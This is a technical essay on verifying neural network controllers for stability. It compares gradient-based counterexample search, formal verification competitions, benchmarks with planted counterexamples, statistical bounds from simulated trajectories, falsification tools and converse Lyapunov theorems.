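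The gradient of a minimum is the gradient of its smallest term. If the search starts outside the set V ≤ c₂, the smallest term is often c₂ − V, so the search lowers V until the state enters the band. Inside the band, V' is usually the smallest term because it is negative wherever the condition holds, so the search begins to raise V'.

At an unwanted equilibrium, V' is 0, so L is not positive there even though the condition fails. But V' is normally positive at some nearby states and negative at others, so the search can still find a violation close to the equilibrium.

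The function L does not cover the requirement that the motion point inwards at the walls of the box. Checking this requirement takes a separate search on each wall, which maximises min(f · n, c₂ − V) with one coordinate held fixed. A twelve-dimensional box has 24 walls, so it needs 24 of these searches.

In discrete time, Yang and colleagues combine both requirements in one function:

L(x) = max(0, min(max(0, F(x)) + c₀H(x⁺), ρ − V(x))).

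Here F(x) = V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x) is positive if V does not fall fast enough, H(x⁺) is the total distance by which the next state overshoots the walls of the box, and c₀ is a positive weight. PGD is also run along the boundary of the box to find where V is lowest, and the threshold ρ is set during training to a multiple of that value.

### Why gradients find what random sampling misses

Suppose L(x) = 0.0001 − (x − 0.3)² on the interval [−1, 1]. The violating states are those within 0.01 of 0.3, so a random state has a 1 per cent chance of being one. With a step size of 1/4, each gradient step halves the distance to 0.3, so the search reaches a violating state from any starting point in at most eight steps.

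The difference grows with the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, let L(x) = 0.0001 − |x − a|², where every coordinate of a is 0.3. The violating states fill about one part in 12 trillion of the box, so random sampling has practically no chance of hitting them, while gradient search needs at most nine steps to reach one.

Random sampling also places most of its states outside the claimed set, where the decrease condition does not apply. For the cartpole, Li and colleagues found that their estimated region of attraction filled less than 1 per cent of the training box. A gradient search that starts outside the claimed set can still move into it.

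However, real objectives are not a single smooth hill, and a gradient only describes the slope at the current state, so the search can fail from most or all starting states.

### What a found state proves

Anyone with the networks and the equations of motion can easily check a violating state by recomputing V and V' there, without trusting or understanding the search that found it.

Rounding is the main complication. Just above 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so if V rises by only 10⁻⁸ in one time step, a 32-bit calculation cannot reliably show whether it rose. Recomputing the values with 64 bits usually settles this.

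*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of an annual contest between verifiers check disputed violations. If two verifiers disagree about a property, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that produces it, and the organisers recompute the network's output in a fixed software environment. One of the contest's benchmarks tests whether a neural controller stabilises a drone in a vertical plane, using 80 randomly chosen bands c₁ < V < c₂.

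Earlier contests accepted an input if it satisfied the constraints within a tolerance. Contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because a property can hold under the exact constraints but fail once they are loosened. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the allowed region. If the recomputed output shows a violation only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers do not count the result against a rival that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases can still depend on the software, since the reference calculation uses rounded numbers.

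A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, because it covers only the states it visited. One tool in the 2026 contest, SobolBox, nevertheless reports a property as proved if its sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so these verdicts gain points overall only if more than 93.75 per cent of them are correct.

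### How a search misses a violation

The basin of a violation is the set of starting states from which the search reaches it. The search finds the violation if a random start falls in this basin, which may be much larger than the violating region itself.

Take the interval [−1, 1] again, and suppose that only starts within an interval of width 0.00001 lead to the violation. Each random start falls there with probability 0.000005, so 100,000 starts all miss it with probability

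(1 − 0.000005)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61 per cent.

If the interval that leads to the violation has width 0.01, each start succeeds with probability 0.005, and 1,000 starts all miss with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The violation could be the same size in both cases. Reducing the probability that every start misses to 1 per cent takes about 920,000 starts with the small basin and 920 with the large one.

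In practice nobody knows the size of the basin in advance, so we cannot calculate the probability of a miss from the number of starts. More state variables can make the basin a much smaller part of the box. If the basin spans a tenth of the box along every axis, one start in a million falls in it with six variables, and one in a trillion with twelve.

The search moves to a local maximum of L that depends on where it starts. If L is still negative there, the search stops, even if L is positive elsewhere. Li and colleagues note in their tutorial that plain gradient descent typically gives only a local optimum.

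**Flat regions.** Yang and colleagues clamp the controller's output to the motor's torque limits. Where the network's output exceeds those limits, a small change in the state leaves the torque unchanged, so the gradient contains no information about how the controller would act further away. Li and colleagues limit the torque with a tanh instead, which never becomes completely flat, but at 99 per cent of the limit its slope is only 2 per cent of the maximum. A ReLU unit that is off also contributes nothing to the gradient. Yang and colleagues use leaky ReLU units, which keep a small slope when they are off.

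The Lyapunov function can be flat too. Li and colleagues compute V with a sigmoid output, whose slope is V(1 − V). This is 0.25 at V = 0.5 but about 0.0001 at V = 0.9999. Their training deliberately pushes V towards 1 outside the region of attraction. A search point that starts there may move thousands of times more slowly than one that starts in the middle of the band, unless the search rescales its steps or draws its starting points inside the band.

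The discrete-time objective of Yang and colleagues has a more serious problem if used for the search as printed. At a state inside the sublevel set where V falls fast enough and the next state stays well inside the box, both F's contribution and H are 0. At a state outside the sublevel set, the outer maximum returns 0. L is therefore 0 and flat at practically every state that satisfies the condition, so a starting point that does not already violate the condition does not move. The search then finds violations no more often than random sampling, and the gradient steps only increase the size of the violations already found. The cut-offs at zero make sense in a training loss, which should ignore states that need no repair, but an implementation should drop them during the search.

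An objective built from a minimum can make the search jump back and forth as it switches between terms. Suppose that along some line V = x and V' = x − 0.499, with c₂ = 0.5, so the violating states lie between 0.499 and 0.5. The search maximises min(x − 0.499, 0.5 − x), which has slope +1 below 0.4995 and −1 above it. With steps of length 0.01, the search from each start approaches 0.4995 and then alternates forever between two states 0.01 apart. One of these is a violating state for only 10 per cent of starts. Extra steps do not help with the other 90 per cent, but smaller steps or more restarts do. Such narrow violating regions are realistic, since Li and colleagues report that small violations can remain near the edges of the band after training.

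A search that takes 100 steps will miss a violation that is 300 steps from its starting point. The right step size can also differ between axes. In one of Li and colleagues' boxes, a drone's angle ranges from −12 to 12 radians and its angular speed from −88.8 to 88.8 radians per second. A step small enough for the angle may be far too short for the speed.

Some methods address these problems with a different kind of search. SobolBox, for example, uses no gradients in its first pass. It spreads sample points evenly through the box, then improves the most promising ones with a swarm of candidates that share the best values found. This can cross flat regions, but it still leaves states unvisited.

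### Choices that change the verdict

Whoever runs the search also decides what counts as a violation, and a small violation over a large area can matter more than a large one at a single state. Suppose a test ignores any V' below a tolerance of 0.0001, to avoid false alarms from rounding. A controller for which V' = 0.00005 throughout part of the band passes the test. Yet V rises by 0.05 along a trajectory that stays in that part for 1,000 seconds, a substantial change when V ranges from 0 to 1.

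A test may also pass a controller when a small share of the search's final states, for example up to 1 per cent, violate the condition. This share depends on how the search works and does not measure how much of the region violates the condition. With the basin of width 0.01 above, about 5 of 1,000 starts reach a violating state, so the controller passes even though one such state is enough to refute the condition. A stronger search could push the share over the limit for the same controller.

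Using the same search for training and the final test weakens the test further, because training removes the violations this search can find and leaves those it tends to miss. The final test should at least use new starts, more steps and more restarts, and preferably a different objective or method. For their drone with twelve state variables, Li and colleagues often still found violations this way after long training. They describe the PGD attack in their final test as strong but do not give its number of steps or restarts, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence from a pass is.

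When a search finds no violating states, there may be none. Yang and colleagues trained a drone controller, which observes its surroundings through six lidar rays, until PGD no longer found violating states. The verifier then proved the condition in 8.9 hours. Yang and colleagues conclude that low-compute gradient searches are good enough to guide training if a proof follows.

### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

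Researchers studying image classifiers encountered the problem of weak searches earlier. An adversarial attack on a classifier looks for a small change to an image that makes the network mislabel it. From 2015, researchers trained classifiers to resist single-step gradient attacks, but many of these networks failed against attacks that took several smaller steps. In 2018, Madry and colleagues made PGD the standard attack for training. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which combines several attacks so that a test does not depend on just one. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the attacks themselves by planting known adversarial examples in networks. If an attack misses a known example, its failure to find others is weak evidence that a network is robust.

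*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers by planting counterexamples that even strong attacks should miss. Its 26 networks classify synthetic inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. The property to prove is that the network gives the same label to every input in a box around a given one. Like a decrease condition, this requires some quantity to stay positive throughout a box.

Each network contains ten planted counterexamples. Every coordinate of a planted input differs from the original input by at least 98 per cent of the permitted amount, so the planted input lies close to a corner of the box of permitted inputs. With 25 coordinates, a box has about 34 million corners.

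The training loss has two parts. One raises the wrong label's score above the right label's on the planted input, up to a margin of 0.01. The other removes other counterexamples, which PGD finds using up to 150 restarts of 150 steps. It also trains on the results of earlier searches, up to 300 per input, because otherwise removing one counterexample tends to bring back another.

Both details were essential. Zhou and colleagues tested four versions of one architecture with and without the limit on the margin. With the limit, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden, compared with 0 to 1.2 without it. They explain that a large margin makes a counterexample easier for attacks to find. In the terms used above, a more severe violation tends to have a larger basin. When they trained only on the latest search results, none of the counterexamples stayed hidden.

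They then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and PGD. The PGD attack used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or up to 5 million steps per input, which is over 200 times as many as the PGD attack used in training. The attacks found counterexamples for 54 of the 260 inputs and none for the other 206. So a stronger search can find counterexamples that the search used in training missed, but it can still miss others.

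In 22 of the networks, at least seven of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden, but in three, at most one did. An attack budget that is enough for one network can therefore be far too small for another. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the hidden counterexamples were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from inputs that the network labels correctly, in boxes that extend 0.5 and 0.2 from their centres.

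The verifiers' own searches also missed most of the 206. The networks with sigmoid units had 11 hidden counterexamples between them. The verifier α,β-CROWN found four of these when it split the input box and none when it split on the inputs of neurons, probably because splitting the box let it search smaller boxes. The paper reports the four out of 11 as 65 per cent because it averages the rates for two networks, one of which has only one hidden counterexample.

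Chance also affects whether the search succeeds. On one network, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 55.6 to 66.7 per cent of the inputs, depending on the random seed, so for at least one input success depended only on the starting points.

The contest adopted a version of this benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in it has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof on one of them probably has a bug.

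Zhou and colleagues hid these counterexamples deliberately, so 206 out of 260 does not estimate how often PGD misses violations in ordinary controllers. In the experiments described here, no one planted violations in a Lyapunov function, and a controller's training has no term that protects them. But counterexample-guided training resembles the second part of their loss, since it removes only the violations that the search finds. Others can survive where the condition is hard to satisfy, such as at states where the motor is already at its limit and the controller cannot make V fall any faster.

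## What simulated trajectories can show

The trajectory check, unlike verification and PGD search, tests the controller's behaviour directly, for example by counting how often a simulated drone recovers from a tilt.

### Setting up the runs

Whoever runs the check decides where the simulations start, how the simulator advances the state, how long each simulation lasts and what counts as convergence.

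The simplest way to draw a starting state from the set V ≤ c₂ is to draw one uniformly from the surrounding box and discard it if V is above c₂. Judging by the average figures of Li and colleagues, the set for a drone with six state variables probably fills roughly 0.16 per cent of the box, so each accepted state takes about 600 draws. The computation is still small, since each draw needs only one evaluation of V. During training they use a faster method, which starts anywhere in the box and lowers V by gradient steps, stopping as soon as the state enters the set. Many of these states therefore end up just inside the boundary. This may make the test harder, but the states are no longer a uniform sample.

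The simulator then advances the state in small time steps. The simplest integrator, forward Euler, computes the next state as x⁺ = x + h f(x, u(x)), where h is the step size. Better integrators, such as Runge–Kutta methods, evaluate f several times per step to reduce the error.

A controller often updates its command less frequently than the simulator updates the state. Kessler and colleagues simulate their gliding drone for 20 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds and hold each command for 0.5 seconds, or 50 steps. A simulation has to reproduce this delay because it can change the outcome. For example, the system x' = u with u = −5x converges if the controller acts continuously. If the controller holds each command for 0.5 seconds, the state changes by −2.5x in that time, from x to −1.5x, so its magnitude grows by half with every command.

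A run usually counts as converged if the state is within some tolerance of the target at the end or, better, throughout the last part of the run. If a proof shows that an inner set V ≤ c₁ is forward invariant, the run can stop when the state enters that set. Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, also require V to fall throughout each run, so the trajectory check is also a partial test of V.

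Li et al. and Niloy et al. each simulate about a million runs per test. Neither paper states the integrator, step size, duration or tolerance, although both groups have released code. Each of these settings can change the result of a test.

### What the check does well

A trajectory check needs no Lyapunov function, so a badly chosen V cannot make a good controller fail the check. The runs can start anywhere, and Niloy and colleagues sample the whole region of interest as well as a sublevel set of V. The check requires only a simulator, not equations that a verifier can bound. More state variables make each step somewhat slower, but the check has no boxes to split, and Li and colleagues could run it on a drone with twelve state variables.

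In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. They started nine runs at different distances from the centre line, and in all of them the aircraft stayed on the runway and moved close to the line.

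They point out that nine runs do not cover all trajectories, and they then ran a reachability analysis with 16,384 cells. It proved that an aircraft starting on the runway and pointing within 10 degrees of its direction gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof covers only images that a second network, trained to imitate runway pictures, can produce. The analysis could not rule out that the aircraft leaves the runway if it starts near the edge and points outwards. Some of these failures are certainly real. An aircraft that starts half a metre from the edge and points 30 degrees outwards crosses the edge in about 0.2 seconds, and the steering formula turns it by only about 4 degrees in that time. None of the nine runs started in such a state.

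### The statistics of a clean result

Let p be the probability that a run fails when its starting state is drawn from a given distribution, such as the uniform distribution over V ≤ c₂. The probability that N independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. This is at most e⁻ᵖᴺ, which falls below 5 per cent once pN exceeds ln 20, or about 3.

If N runs produce no failure, the probability of failure per run is below about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. A million clean runs give a bound of 3 in a million, and a bound of one in a billion requires 3 billion runs. The bound does not depend on the number of state variables.

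N is the number of runs, not states. A 20-second run with a step of 0.01 seconds passes through 2,000 states, but each state follows from the one before, so they are not 2,000 independent tests. The bound also assumes that the team does not choose which runs to report based on their results. Suppose a controller has p = 3/N and a team tests it in batches of N runs until one batch has no failures. Each batch has about a 5 per cent chance of having no failures, so the team is more likely than not to get such a batch within 14 attempts.

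A more serious limitation is that p depends on the distribution of starting states. Suppose a controller fails throughout a box that is 0.3 times as wide as the surrounding box in every direction. In two dimensions, the failing box fills 9 per cent of the surrounding one, and at least one of a few dozen uniformly sampled runs will almost certainly start inside it. In twelve dimensions, it fills 0.3¹², or about 0.00005 per cent. A million uniform samples then hit it 0.53 times on average, and the probability that they all miss is 59 per cent. Raising the chance of a hit to 95 per cent takes about 5.6 million samples. Yet a drone in use might often start inside the failing box.

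Uniform sampling also places few states near the middle of a high-dimensional box. A box around the target that is half as wide in each of the twelve directions contains one in 4,096 of the samples, or about 244 of a million. If the drone always starts at a random state in this inner box, a million clean runs show only that it fails less than 1.2 per cent of the time (3/244). It is therefore better to sample from the starting states expected in use, or to test several distributions and give a bound for each.

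The same rule applies when samples estimate a volume. Li and colleagues used 50 million points to estimate how much of the region of attraction lies in the inner set V ≤ c₁, which their decrease condition leaves out. For their systems with six state variables, no point landed in the inner set, and they report its share as 0 per cent. For the drone, roughly 80,000 of the points would have landed in the region of attraction, so the result supports an upper limit of about 0.004 per cent rather than a share of zero.

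When some runs fail, the count gives an interval for the failure rate. Evaluators judge the most capable learned robot controllers of 2026 by such counts. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 51 to 70 per cent for its success rate. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) also ranks robot controllers by how often they complete tasks, and language models take the first two places. These counts measure task success rather than stability, since a robot can keep its balance and still pick up the wrong object. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves but can complete tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller, so the stability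 may come from that controller. The rates also depend on the choice of scenes. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues designed their scenarios to bring out failures, and they warn that their failure rates do not reflect the real world.

### How a run can give the wrong verdict

The 3/N bound concerns the verdicts that the simulator returns. If these are wrong, more runs do not help.

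**Duration.** Convergence concerns behavior over unlimited time, but every simulation stops. Suppose each run lasts 20 seconds and passes if the state ends within 0.01 of the target, 0. The stable system x' = −0.1x, started at 1, reaches only 0.135 and fails. It would need about 46 seconds to pass. The unstable system x' = 0.01x, started at 0.005, grows only to 0.0061 and passes, although it would leave the tolerance after about 69 seconds. With several state variables, a slow instability like this can go unnoticed because the other variables converge quickly, so the state comes close to the target and drifts away only after the run ends.

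The state can cycle around the target forever while staying within the tolerance. For example, a controller might always move the state 0.01 per step towards a target at 0. From x = 1.004, the state reaches 0.004 after 100 steps and then alternates between −0.006 and 0.004. With a tolerance of 0.01, the run counts as converged. With a tolerance of 0.005 applied only to the final state, whether the run passes depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd. Applying the smaller tolerance to every state in the last part of the run reveals the cycle.

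Some systems also depend on an outside signal, such as wind or a motor's loss of strength. A robust guarantee has to cover every permitted signal, but each simulation uses only one. For example, let x' = (θ − 0.5)x, where the signal θ can take any value between 0 and 1. With θ(t) = 0.4 + 0.4 cos t, the average growth rate is −0.1 and x converges. If θ stays at 0.8, a value this signal reaches in every cycle, x grows without limit.

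Niloy and colleagues use the same test signal in every run of a given system. In their pendulum, θ is the fraction of the motor's torque that reaches the arm. It can take any value from 0.2 to 1 and change by up to 0.1 per second. The test signal is θ(t) = 0.6 + 0.4 cos(0.25t), which starts at full strength and takes 12.6 seconds to reach its minimum. If the arm settles within three seconds, it receives at least 89 per cent of the torque throughout that time. They never test a motor that starts at 20 per cent, although their claim covers this case.

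Their drone has to withstand forces of up to 2 newtons along each axis that change by at most 0.5 newtons per second, but the forces in the test change by up to 3.8 newtons per second. Niloy and colleagues take the drone's success as a sign that the controller copes with more than it was trained for, which is reasonable for fast changes. However, the test doesn't include a steady push in one direction, which is also within the required limits and may be harder to withstand than a force that keeps reversing. The test would be stronger with a new force signal drawn for each run and with constant forces at the extremes included. The 3/N bound would then cover random combinations of starting states and signals.

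**The integrator.** Forward Euler uses the rate of change at the start of each step. Backward Euler uses the rate at the end, x⁺ = x + h f(x⁺), so it has to solve an equation for x⁺. For the system x' = λx, forward Euler multiplies the state by 1 + hλ at each step, and backward Euler by 1/(1 − hλ). With a step of 0.1, both can give the wrong verdict:

| System | True factor per step | Forward Euler | Backward Euler |
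|---|---|---|---|
| x' = 30x (unstable) | 20.1 | 4 | −0.5 |
| x' = −30x (stable) | 0.05 | −2 | 0.25 |

Backward Euler halves the magnitude of the unstable state at each step, so that state appears to converge, while forward Euler doubles the magnitude of the stable state, which then appears to diverge. In both cases the computed state changes sign at every step, which the true state never does. Anyone who plots the run would notice the sign changes, but a program that only counts converged runs would not detect them. Both methods give the correct verdict when the step is below 0.067.

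For other systems, simulation can be misleading even with a small time step. The oscillator x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ has no friction, so its state circles the origin at a constant distance. Backward Euler multiplies this distance by 1/√(1 + h²) at each step. With h = 0.01, the distance shrinks by only 0.005 per cent per step, but after 1,000 seconds it is 0.7 per cent of its starting value. Forward Euler makes the distance grow at the same rate.

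Li and colleagues encountered a problem of this kind in training, where they simulate trajectories to decide how far to enlarge the box. They warn that a large step can make convergent trajectories look non-convergent. They also note that a partly trained controller can make the system stiff, meaning some quantities change much faster than others. Forward Euler with a step of 0.001 seconds was often sufficient for their training loss. A simple safeguard for any trajectory check is to repeat some runs with half the step and see whether any trajectories are classified differently.

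### Searching for bad trajectories

Random runs rarely find a failure that only a few starting states or signals produce. Falsification tools search for such failures by optimisation. They vary the starting state and any outside signal, simulate the trajectory, and use the result to choose what to simulate next.

The search minimizes a number called robustness, which measures how close a run came to failing. Engineers first write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The tool then computes the robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it. For example, if the state has to stay within 0.01 of the target from second 10 to second 20, the robustness is the smallest value of 0.01 − |x(t)| in that period, where x(t) is the state's deviation from the target. A run that strays as far as 0.004 from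 the target has a robustness of 0.006, and one that strays as far as 0.03 has a robustness of −0.02.

PGD search does the same with the decrease condition, but it needs gradients. Falsification tools usually treat the simulator as a black box and use methods such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a local optimum. Many build on the toolboxes Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011).

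*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools in an annual competition. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial, and the organisers also run uniform random sampling for comparison. The organisers declare no winner because the tools support different benchmarks and some need tuning for each benchmark.

A controller can have a low failure rate under random sampling and still have a failure that is easy to find. In one benchmark, a neural network holds a levitating magnet at a reference position, which changes during the run. If the magnet is too far from the reference, it must come within a tolerance in at most 2 seconds and stay there for 1 second. With a tolerance of 0.005 plus 3 per cent of the reference, random sampling found a violation in every trial, after 39 simulations on average. With 4 per cent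 instead of 3, it found none in ten trials, a total of 15,000 simulations. By the 3/N rule, fewer than 0.02 per cent of random signals violate this looser requirement. Yet ForeSee, a tool based on Breach, found a violation in nine of its ten trials, after 326 simulations on average in those nine.

How the benchmark describes the signals also matters. When the organisers fixed the reference signal to three constant segments, random sampling succeeded in four of ten trials and ForeSee in five. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to propose signals based on earlier results, succeeded in all ten. In another benchmark, a car with an automatic transmission has to keep its speed below 120 for 20 seconds. Random sampling never found a violation, while GLLMPro found one in the first simulation of every trial. The prompts include the signal names, throttle and brake, so GPT-5 could probably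 infer that full throttle was worth trying.

Reported violations can also be false alarms, so the organisers simulate them again where their software supports the benchmark. They could not confirm some of the violations reported by the tool FalCAuN, which samples the signals only at discrete times. If a requirement says that an event must happen at some point, and it happens only between two samples, the tool reports a violation that did not occur.

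For one controller, a recurrent neural network that regulates a steam condenser, no tool found a violation. The 3/N rule gives a bound only for the random runs, because each optimised run depends on the results of earlier ones.

The search method Part-X also tries to provide a statistical bound. It divides the space of signals into regions, fits a statistical model of the robustness in each, and estimates what share of all signals violates the requirement. The competition results give reason for caution. One requirement is that the transmission stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With signals of a fixed format, random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of signals cause one. Part-X found violations in all ten trials, but its 95 per cent upper bound on the share of violating signals was zero.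 Khandait and colleagues print these bounds without analysing them. Such a bound is reliable only if the fitted model is accurate, whereas the 3/N bound needs no model of the robustness.

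## When trajectories converge but the Lyapunov condition fails

The linear system x₁' = −x₁ + 4x₂, x₂' = −x₂, introduced earlier, is stable although V = x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the origin, rises at the state (1, 1). The second variable decays as e⁻ᵗ. The first equals (x₁(0) + 4t x₂(0))e⁻ᵗ, which may grow for a while but decays in the end. The derivative of this V is

V' = −2x₁² + 8x₁x₂ − 2x₂²,

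which is positive whenever x₁/x₂ lies between about 0.27 and 3.73. These states form a wedge from 15 to 75 degrees and another one opposite, so V rises in a third of all directions. From the state (1, 1), V climbs from 2 to about 3.8 before it falls, and it takes about 1.7 units of time to get back to 2.

This system passes any trajectory check that runs long enough. A PGD search refutes the certificate almost immediately, since one in three random starting states already violates the Lyapunov condition. Lowering the threshold on V often makes a certificate valid, but it does not help here because the wedges of violating states reach the origin.

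A different V does help, such as the x₁² + 5x₂² given earlier. Solving PA + AᵀP = −Q for P, with A the matrix of the system and Q the identity matrix, gives another one:

V = 0.5x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 4.5x₂², with V' = −(x₁² + x₂²).

The decrease condition now holds at every state except the origin, and the closed loop has not changed, so the earlier failure came from the certificate, not the controller.

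The first V measures distance, so its rise still shows a real overshoot, in which V can grow by a factor of up to 2.5. If the 4 were 40, V could grow more than 200-fold and the system would still be stable. A drone with such an overshoot might reach states where the linear equations no longer describe it.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* proves contraction throughout a region for a drone with ten state variables, then simulates flights from ten random starting states in that region. Some flights leave the region and spend time where the proof does not apply, but the controller brings them back and settles them on the commanded path.

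### Why a stable closed loop has some Lyapunov function

Lyapunov's theorem shows that a system is stable if a suitable function V exists, and converse theorems show that such a V exists if the system is stable. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) surveys the converse theorems. Lyapunov proved the converse for linear systems, where stability guarantees that the equation for P above has a suitable solution.

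For nonlinear systems, the Uruguayan mathematician José Luis Massera constructed V from the trajectories themselves:

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ w(|x(t)|) dt,

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x, and w is a function that is zero at zero and positive elsewhere. As the state moves along its trajectory, the integral loses its first part, so V' = −w(|x|), which is negative. The function w has to shrink fast enough near zero to make the integral finite and V differentiable. For the linear system above, w(s) = s² gives exactly 0.5x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 4.5x₂².

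In 1955, Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil submitted papers less than two months apart that strengthened this result. They showed that an infinitely differentiable V exists even if the equations of motion are only continuous. The result therefore covers a controller built from ReLU units, whose output is continuous but has kinks. According to Kellett, Kurzweil's version applies to the whole region of attraction.

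The theorems assume that the equilibrium is stable as well as attracting. The swing-up controller described earlier does not meet this assumption, even though almost all of its trajectories reach the top. For a controller that does, some V satisfies the decrease condition throughout the region of attraction, so a state that violates the condition rules out only the chosen V.

The Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov went further and characterised the region of attraction exactly. A set is the region of attraction if there is a function W that is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the set, approaches 1 at the set's boundary, and satisfies

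W' = −Ψ(x)(1 − W),

where Ψ is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. For x' = −x + x³, the function W = x² has the derivative −2x²(1 − x²), so it satisfies the equation with Ψ = 2x². It reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, which are the ends of the region of attraction.

Li and colleagues train V to approximate such a function, W(x) = tanh(a∫₀^∞ |x(t)|ᵖ dt), where a and p are constants. They compute the target values from simulated trajectories. Simulating every trajectory until it converges would be slow, so they simulate only a short stretch and use the network's own value at the end of it to estimate the rest of the integral.

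Zubov's equation may also explain the small violations that Li and colleagues find near the edges of the band after training. In the one-dimensional example, W' equals −2W(1 − W), which is −0.5 at W = 0.5 but only about −0.02 at W = 0.01 and at W = 0.99. A network that approximates W with a small error is therefore most likely to get the sign of V' wrong near the inner and outer thresholds.

### What a chosen family of functions can miss

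A network can closely match the values of a valid Lyapunov function and still violate the decrease condition, because V' depends on the slope. In the same example, V = x² + 0.001 sin(1000x) stays within 0.001 of x², but their slopes differ by up to 1, so V rises at many states with |x| below 0.5.

Some families of functions contain no valid V. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) studies the system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, which converges to the origin from every state. The function log(1 + x²) + y² proves this, but no polynomial or ratio of polynomials can, because x overshoots too far. From (1, 10), for example, x climbs to about 810 before it falls. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) shows that if a polynomial system converges exponentially near its equilibrium, as this one does, a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on any bounded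 part of the region of attraction. The obstacle therefore applies to claims about the whole plane, whereas verifiers work in a bounded box.

A more recent example has no polynomial Lyapunov function even close to the equilibrium. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved a conjecture about polynomial systems in which every term has the same degree. In polar coordinates, their system is

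r' = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ' = r².

The state circles the origin, and its distance from the origin grows at about 44 per cent of angles. A single outward sweep can multiply that distance by 34, but each complete half-turn reduces it to about 4 per cent of its starting value. The function r² exp(−5 sin 2θ) decreases along every trajectory. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that no real-analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near each point) can do the same on any neighbourhood of the origin.

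This result also rules out tanh and sigmoid networks of any size as strict Lyapunov functions for this system near the origin, because such networks are real-analytic. The practical effect is limited, partly because the system has no linear part at its equilibrium. Engineers usually design controllers so that the controlled system has a stable linear part there, and a quadratic V then works nearby. Excluding a small set around the origin from the condition also removes the obstacle, because a tanh network can approximate both the values and the slopes of the valid V in the remaining band.

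### Controllers that passed one check and failed two

Li and colleagues tested their training method with parts of it left out. In the first stage of the full method, they train the controller and V together so that V approximates Zubov's function. They draw training states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and enlarge the training box to include the states that convergent trajectories visit. The second stage is counterexample-guided training.

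The paper compares four versions on a cartpole, with four state variables, and on a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six. The results were the same for both systems, except that the paper gives no formal result for the drone after full training.

| Training | Trajectory check | PGD search | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% (cartpole only) |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
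| Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, random sampling of states | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of training runs that passed, not of simulated trajectories. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds. They do not say how many runs this comparison used. If it also used five, a result of 100 per cent is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55 per cent.

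Every controller trained by the methods in the two bottom rows failed the trajectory check, so passing it was not automatic. The first-stage controllers all passed, yet PGD found states that violated the Lyapunov condition for every one of them. The linear example showed the same pattern. A flaw in V is a likely cause here, because the first stage minimises errors averaged over sampled states, which can leave larger errors at a few states. Li and colleagues also got better results when they gave relatively little weight to the term that directly penalises errors in V'.

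However, the comparison does not prove that V alone was at fault, because the second stage also adjusts the controller, so the cartpole controllers that passed formal verification are not the ones the first stage produced. Li and colleagues describe the earlier controllers as "almost working", with almost all trajectories from the set converging, but do not state how many trajectories may fail to converge before a controller fails the check. Freezing the controller after the first stage and retraining only V would have shown whether the controller also needed to change.

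Many training methods don't determine whether a violation is the fault of the controller or of the Lyapunov function V. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), for example, uses an additional network to turn random noise into states that violate the Lyapunov condition, then retrains both V and the controller on them. This is a sensible way to obtain a V and a controller that match, but it may needlessly change a controller that was already stable.

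### A drone with twelve state variables

The same disagreement remained unresolved for Li and colleagues' largest system, a drone that moves in three dimensions. They sampled more than a million trajectories from the set V ≤ c₂ and all of them converged, but after training, longer PGD searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition. The training time they list for this drone, about 79 minutes, covers only the first stage, so the controllers they report may be first-stage controllers, like those in the second row of the table.

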